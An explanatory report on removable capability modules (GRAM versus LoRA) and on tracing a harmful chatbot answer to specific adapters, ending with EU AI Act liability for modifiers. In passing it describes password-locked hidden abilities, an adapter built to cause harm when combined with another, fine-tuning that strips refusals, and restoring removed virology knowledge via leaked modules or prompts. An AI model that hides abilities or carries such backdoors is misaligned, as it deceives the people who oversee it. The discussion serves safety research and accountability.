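The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to the filtered model at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, and so did the ratio after relearning.

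Part of the improvement in resistance comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had 512 sequences, while the original training data grew with the model. This sample equaled about 22% of the training data on each removed subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The same small sample achieves less against a larger model, but the test did not measure how an attacker would do if their data grew as well.

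The falling ratio on removed subjects is also measured against a baseline that improves with model size. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. A developer worried about a fixed level of danger, such as enough knowledge to help someone make a weapon, would therefore need to test for that level directly.

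The evidence is thinnest for the largest models, because the researchers trained each method only once at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. GRAM's virology score was also unusually high at 5 billion weights. The researchers attribute this to changing how they combined updates during training without making a matching change to how often the model saw dual-use text.

### Where GRAM did better than LoRA

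LoRA's results in these experiments strengthen the case for ordinary adapters. A developer could filter the dangerous subjects out of the base model's training data, then train a LoRA adapter for each subject. With only virology switched on, this worked about as well as GRAM. The comparison may have favored LoRA, because there was little dual-use data and the models were trained on it only briefly. Roland and colleagues note that LoRA may do less well when there is more to learn.

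When the researchers switched on all four subjects at once, GRAM's virology score stayed about the same, but LoRA's scores fell in every category, including general text. The difference matters for access control because a biosecurity laboratory may need both virology and specialized code. Four modules that work well together allow 2⁴ = 16 profiles, whereas four adapters that work well only one at a time allow five, including the one with no adapter.

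Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. Training never switched on all four together. The shape of the modules may not be the reason. When the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA matrices in a model with 100 million weights, they got similar results on both the kept and the removed subjects. If combinations also work with this version, a developer could keep the LoRA format and change only the training method.

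#### When half the labels are missing

GRAM also had an advantage when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabeled text as general, so the base model trained on unlabeled virology papers. GRAM switched on every module for unlabeled text and updated all the weights.

With all the dual-use modules removed, GRAM's compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its score on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 versus 0.99. The test used models with 400 million weights, and GRAM worked well only after the researchers made its modules much smaller.

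Their explanation is that labeled papers first make the virology module good at predicting virology. When the model later trains on an unlabeled virology paper, most of what it learns goes into that module. They have not tested this directly.

Missing labels could cause more trouble in practice than in this experiment, which removed labels at random. A real labeling system might consistently miss certain kinds of text, such as virology discussions in less common languages. If the system never labels such text, the virology module may not learn to recognize it. Roland and colleagues list these non-random errors as an open question.

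### Limits of removable capabilities

Some dangerous knowledge is too close to useful knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Understanding a software flaw, for example, helps people both repair and exploit it. Removing a GRAM module for cybersecurity would take away much of both kinds of knowledge, so a company that defends hospitals against hackers would need the same module as a hacker. Access control then depends on deciding which users to trust.

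The experiments also labeled text by its source. The virology module learned from scientific papers, while any web page about viruses that appeared in the general data would have counted as general text. The results therefore show that GRAM can remove much of the ability to predict specialized papers, which is narrower than removing all knowledge of their subject.

These tests measure ability only by loss, which usually predicts how well a model will perform real tasks. Nobody checked whether removing a module stopped the model from giving useful help with dangerous tasks. A few examples suggest that the removal is at least specific. When the researchers removed the virology module, the model's errors on a sentence about herpes rose mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral", not on ordinary grammar. The researchers chose the sentences to illustrate this effect, so the examples are weaker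 evidence than the averages.

The researchers did not test GRAM after instruction tuning, which could weaken the separation between the module and the general weights. If the tuning examples include detailed answers about viruses and the developer updates all the weights, the general weights may learn some of the virology that the module was meant to contain.

GRAM has also not been tested at the scale of the most capable models. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, one thirty-fifth as many as GPT-3. Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take considerable effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Anthropic has not applied it to any of its production models and says it may never do so.

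Even if the method works at that scale, it suits only some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering can make a model more resistant to tampering, though one attempt on gpt-oss failed. Filtering seems much less durable for simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. A children's tutor couldn't use a removable module to withhold the toxic dose of paracetamol, because such facts appear throughout ordinary medical writing. These cases still need refusal training, a guardrail or a safety adapter.

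#### What happens when a module leaks or the model learns again

When a capability is removable, an attacker needs to obtain a missing file rather than delete an unwanted one. A virology module with 49.2 million weights takes about 98 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is small enough to copy quickly. If the developer has published the rest of the model and the module later leaks, anyone with the public files can restore the capability. The developer would have to keep the module secret for as long as anyone used that model. Separately filtered models avoid this problem because a stolen virology model would not contain a small part that could be added to the public one.

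Signatures can't prevent this, since the attacker wants the genuine module. On a customer's servers, encryption and attestation can help keep a vetted laboratory from copying its module, though they have the same flaws as before. The safest choice for customers, devices and public downloads that don't need the capability is to leave the module out.

A model may also recover missing knowledge without changes to its weights if a user puts enough virology text into the prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one commenter argues that removal is still useful because the attacker has to supply and process a large amount of text each time, and a provider can watch for such prompts. Providers can't monitor prompts to a downloaded model, so in that case removal only makes the attack more work.

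## Tracing a harmful output to its source

When a model gives a harmful answer, an operator that keeps its adapters separate can switch one off and run the same request again. This is the most direct way adapters help trace a fault. But a single rerun proves very little, because language models generate text partly at random. Even thousands of reruns can't show whether an adapter added the harmful behavior or brought out something the base model could already do.

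### Rebuilding the system that gave the answer

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. The chatbot runs two adapters on one base model. Adapter A adds knowledge of medicines, and adapter B makes the answers shorter. Before testing either adapter, the operator has to recover the exact conditions of the request:

- the version and numerical precision of the base model
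- the version and strength of each adapter, and whether the server had merged it
- the router's decision, if the system chooses adapters for each request
- everything the model read, including system prompts, earlier messages and any documents the application added
- the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of words is
- the version and settings of any guardrail model

An update log can show which adapter versions were live on the day of the harmful output, but the operator also needs a record of the individual request. If the operator has to roll back the service immediately, it should keep a copy of the faulty version for testing.

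The operator then reruns the request many times with nothing changed. If 1,000 runs produce no harmful answers, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. In that case, either the customer was very unlucky or something is missing from the record, such as a document the application looked up.

Once the fault reappears, the operator can switch off A alone, then B alone, then both. The router's original decision should stay fixed throughout. Otherwise, switching off A might lead the router to load a third adapter, and the test would no longer isolate the effect of removing A.

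### How many times to repeat the request

The table shows invented results for the pharmacy's request.

| Configuration | Runs with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 1% |
| Base model with A | 3% |
| Base model with B | 2% |
| Base model with A and B | 20% |

If the operator switches off A and runs the request once, it will probably get a harmless answer. But it would get one 80% of the time even with both adapters on, so a single harmless answer is very weak evidence that A caused the harmful output.

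If the two adapters' effects added, A would raise the rate by 2 points and B by 1, taking it from 1% to 4%. The measured rate is 20%, so the interaction is 20 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 16 points. With 1,000 runs of each configuration, the margin of error for the interaction is about 3 points. With only 20 runs of each, it is about 20 points, which is larger than the interaction.

Small differences take even more runs to detect. The operator would need about 2,300 runs with B and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that B alone raises the rate from 1% to 2%. The extra runs may not be worthwhile, because the large effect of the combination is already clear.

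Turning off the randomness would make the answers easier to compare, but the system tested would differ from the one customers use. If the model always picks the most likely next word, it may never give an answer that customers see in 20% of runs.

Someone also has to grade thousands of answers, and an AI judge will make mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in every configuration. The base model's measured rate would then be about 2%, double the true rate of 1%. The interaction would hardly change, because it adds two of the rates and subtracts the other two, so the error almost cancels out.

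### Dividing the increase between the adapters

The two adapters together raise the rate by 19 points, from 1% to 20%. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide this increase by averaging each adapter's contribution over the possible orders of adding them:

- If the operator adds A first, A contributes 3 − 1 = 2 points and B contributes 20 − 3 = 17.
- If it adds B first, B contributes 2 − 1 = 1 point and A contributes 20 − 2 = 18.

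The average is 10 points for A and 9 for B. These shares add up to the full 19 points, which makes them useful for a summary or for comparing many incidents.

Adapter A's share is the 2 points it causes alone plus half of the 16-point interaction, and adapter B's is the 1 point it causes alone plus the other half. The method splits the interaction equally whatever caused it, so the shares don't identify a faulty adapter.

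A may often give a dose followed by a warning about the daily maximum, and B may shorten the answer by dropping the warning. In that case, both developers may have done careful work. Alternatively, B's developer may have deliberately built it to cause harm when loaded with A, which Ding showed is possible. Either explanation could produce the four rates in the table, and therefore the same shares of 10 and 9. To tell which is correct, the operator would need to look at the answers, the training data and what each developer had promised.

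The shares are also a poor guide to which adapter to remove. Switching off A lowers the rate by 18 points, to 2%, and switching off B lowers it by 17, to 3%. Either would prevent most of the harm, so the pharmacy should probably remove the less useful adapter. Here, it needs knowledge of medicines more than it needs shorter answers.

The operator can calculate a minimum chance that the customer's answer needed each adapter. In 100 runs with both adapters, about 20 answers are harmful. With A off, only about two are. Even if those two runs are also harmful with A on, the other 18 harmful answers needed A, so the chance that the customer's answer needed A is at least 90%. The same calculation gives at least 85% for B. At least 15 of the 20 harmful answers must have needed both adapters, so blaming only one adapter would usually be wrong.

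As in *The Hydra Effect*, switching off one part at a time can miss a cause. If adapter A alone, adapter B alone and the two together all produced harmful answers in 20% of runs, an operator that tested only single removals would see no change and clear both adapters. Testing every combination of two adapters, a system prompt, a guardrail and a document search would take 2⁵ = 32 configurations, or 32,000 runs at 1,000 per configuration.

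The operator can't switch off the base model, so this method uses it as the baseline and attributes to it only the 1% that remains without adapters. But the 16-point interaction may also depend on the base model, and the same two adapters might be harmless together on a different one.

### Did the adapter teach the behavior or bring it out?

Researchers distinguish teaching a model a new ability from eliciting one it already has but doesn't normally show. If adapter A taught the chatbot to give dangerous doses, deleting A removes that ability. But if A only elicited an ability of the base model, another adapter or a well-chosen prompt could elicit it again.

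#### How little training can bring out an ability

Experiments that change very few weights suggest that fine-tuning often elicits abilities a model already has. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Donoway and colleagues, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

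*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further with an adapter of 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes. These numbers control how strongly the adapter applies fixed random changes to the main directions in the base model's weights. Training the adapter with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 76% to 91%.

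The adapter's 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, enough to store about 26 letters and far too little to explain arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the base model. The size of the gain is less certain, because in a separate experiment the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on the same test and the trained one at 91.8%. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the adapter achieved about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make the ability unusually easy to bring out.

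The training method also affects how large an adapter needs to be. When the same model learned from written solutions instead of rewards, training 13 parameters raised its GSM8K score only to 83%. A developer may therefore need a larger adapter because the training method is less efficient, rather than because the adapter teaches a new ability.

Most adapters are large enough to store new facts, so an adapter's size alone can't show that a harmful output came from the base model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rank-32 LoRA adapter matched the accuracy of models trained by reinforcement learning while changing only 0.27% to 0.49% of the weights. It concludes that the base model already had the necessary reasoning patterns, partly because the training mainly affected a few points where the base model gave several possible next words similar probabilities. But 0.27%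 of a model with 8 billion weights is about 22 million weights, enough to store many new facts.

Even a tiny adapter can add something new to a model's behavior. For example, it could make a model that can already write about medicines follow a very short rule, "leave out warnings". The ability to write the harmful answer would then come from the base model, and the habit of doing so from the adapter. An investigation should examine the two separately, because the base provider is better placed to limit the ability and the adapter's author is better placed to correct the habit.

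#### Measuring how much the model had to learn

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the difference. As a model goes through its training examples for the first time, the developer records its loss on each example just before training on it. Loss here measures, in bits, how much the correct answer surprises the model. The developer then subtracts the finished model's average loss on new examples:

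EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and L_final is the average loss at the end. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much useful information the model learned from the examples.

Two hypothetical models each start with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish with a loss of 0.1 after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 0.1 after only five examples, so its EDL is about 5 × 1.9 = 9.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 1.05, so its EDL is about 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 bits. Testing only before and after training would give the same results for both, but the first model probably had most of the ability already.

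This example is simplified, as are those in the paper, which is mainly theoretical. Donoway and colleagues point out that learning the expected answer format also causes a quick early improvement, which an investigator could mistake for a hidden ability. *Bits That Count* reports tests of real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions. In these tests, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and a single example was sometimes enough to elicit it.

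The pharmacy couldn't calculate the EDL of adapter A from the file alone. It would also need the losses recorded during training, which perhaps only A's developer has. It could instead fine-tune a copy of the base model on a few examples of the harmful behavior and see how quickly the model learned it.

#### What the off switch shows

If harmful answers to a request become much rarer when the operator switches off adapter A, A contributed to them on that request, with that base model and those settings. The base model may still be able to give the same answers without A.

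In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, giving the model worked examples or writing the beginning of its answer for it worked fairly well, and changing its activations directly was ineffective. A base model that gives only harmless answers to plain requests could therefore have a hidden ability that a little training would reveal.

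The operator can try these techniques on the base model with both adapters off. Success would show that the ability is easy to reach without the adapters, but failure is harder to interpret because a stronger technique might have worked. Roland and colleagues could compare their relearning results with those of models never trained on the removed subject. The pharmacy has no such model, since it doesn't know everything its base model was trained on.

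Looking inside the combined model doesn't fully separate the adapter's effects from those of the base weights either. The adapter's contribution to each layer can be measured separately, but after the first adapted layer, the base weights receive input that the adapter has already changed. Yoshida and colleagues saw a related effect when they swapped activations between runs of models with introspection adapters. The models' judgments about their own safety depended mainly on the output of the base weights in the later layers, although the adapter had been trained for the task. An introspection adapter could suggest possible causes, but the one Shenoy and colleagues tested found many of a model's behaviors without finding the central aim behind them.

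The distinction affects who needs to act. If the pharmacy can get the same dangerous advice from the base model with a simple prompt, removing A or B protects only its own customers. The pharmacy should also warn the base provider, because other companies' adapters could cause the same problem.

### The same investigation with a fully fine-tuned model

Suppose the pharmacy had instead fine-tuned all the model's weights on A's and B's training data together. If the training had the same effects, running the request on the base model and the fine-tuned model would give rates of 1% and 20%. The comparison would show that fine-tuning caused the problem, but not which data were involved. The fine-tuned model has no separate part for A that the pharmacy could switch off.

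To fill in the other two rows of the table, the pharmacy would have to train one new model on A's data alone and another on B's. That could take days and would require the original data. The new models might also differ from the old one for unrelated reasons, such as the random order of the training examples.

Saved checkpoints help, but they can mislead because the results depend on the order of training. If the developer trained on A's data first and saved the model before starting on B's, the pharmacy can measure rates of 1% before either dataset, 3% after A's and 20% after both. B then appears responsible for 17 of the 19 added points. If the developer had trained in the opposite order, A would appear responsible for 18. Each set of checkpoints covers only one of the two orders that the Shapley calculation averages.

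Separate adapters give the operator all four results without further training. This is an advantage, especially when the adapters come from different companies and neither will share its data. The advantage depends on the developers having trained the adapters independently. If B's developer trained it with A loaded, running B alone puts it in conditions it wasn't trained for, and the 2% in the table would be hard to interpret.

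Operators can switch off system prompts as easily as adapters if they have access to all of the prompts. A guardrail's log shows whether it missed a dangerous dose, without a rerun. Adapters therefore make faults easier to trace than full fine-tuning does, but no easier than changing behavior with text the operator can read.

### Who is legally responsible

An incident like the pharmacy's may involve the base model's provider, two adapter authors and the company that combined their work. The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. But Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act itself doesn't say who is responsible after someone else modifies the model.

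The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines. Under these guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The main indication is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional cases, and most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

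#### Where a typical adapter falls

A common approximation, which the guidelines also use, puts training computation at 6 × weights × tokens, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For a base model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

- Training the base took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
- A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

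Suppose the developer trains the adapter on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, three times over, for a total of 30 million tokens. This takes somewhat less than 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because the computer doesn't calculate updates for the base weights.

The threshold is about 170,000 times higher. To reach it, the developer would have to train the adapter on about 5 trillion tokens, which would be unlike any adapter described so far.

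If a developer doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original model needed, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The adapter in this example would still be about 23,000 times below the lower threshold.

#### Why computation is a poor measure of risk

An adapter can make a model much more dangerous without approaching the threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues removed most of a small Llama model's refusals with 20,000 training examples, the number used in this calculation. The 13-parameter adapter shows that a small update can also bring out a large change in measured ability.

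The European Commission could reply that computation is only an indication, and that the test is whether the change is significant. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, describes this as a case-by-case assessment. On that reading, an adapter that removed a powerful model's refusals might make its author a provider. However, the Commission describes the exceptional cases as those above the one-third threshold, so an adapter author would have good reason to think the duties don't apply.

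If a modifier became a provider, its ordinary documentation duties would cover only the modification, including the changes it made and any new training data. For an adapter, this information could easily be stored with the adapter file. A modifier of a model with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce that risk.

The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

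#### A separate rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats models differently from AI systems, which are products built around models. When someone modifies a system, its use can matter far more than how much computation the modification took. If the modification makes the system high-risk, the modifier may become its new provider, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a European research center on regulation.

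Suppose a company adds an adapter to a general chatbot so that it can score job applicants, and recruiters mainly rely on the scores. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidance would treat such a tool as high-risk. The company could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system, even though training the adapter took a tiny fraction of the computation needed to become a model provider. Writing a system prompt for the same purpose might have the same legal result.

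Mayer Brown notes that if the original provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the draft guidance counts those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The provider may then already have the duties for a high-risk system. Those duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as recruitment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI used as a safety component in certain products.

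#### Provider status and fault

A company can be a provider under the AI Act without being to blame for a particular harm. The Commission's guidelines apply only to the Act, so a court deciding whether the pharmacy's customer is owed compensation would have to look at other laws and the contracts between the companies.

In the invented case, the evidence points first to whoever chose to run A and B together. Each adapter alone gave harmful answers in no more than 3% of runs, and their authors may not have known about each other. If the pharmacy made that choice, it could have tested the combination before releasing it. It would be less to blame if A's author had promised that A was safe with B, or if B's author had designed the harmful interaction. The base provider would be more to blame if it knew that a few training examples could lead the model to give dangerous medical advice and didn't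 tell its customers.

Contracts can settle some questions of responsibility for harmful outputs in advance. An adapter's author could list the base model versions, adapter strengths and other adapters it has tested, and accept responsibility for faults within those limits. The operator would accept responsibility for any other combination. Both would need the operator to keep complete request records, since otherwise nobody could show which combination produced the output.
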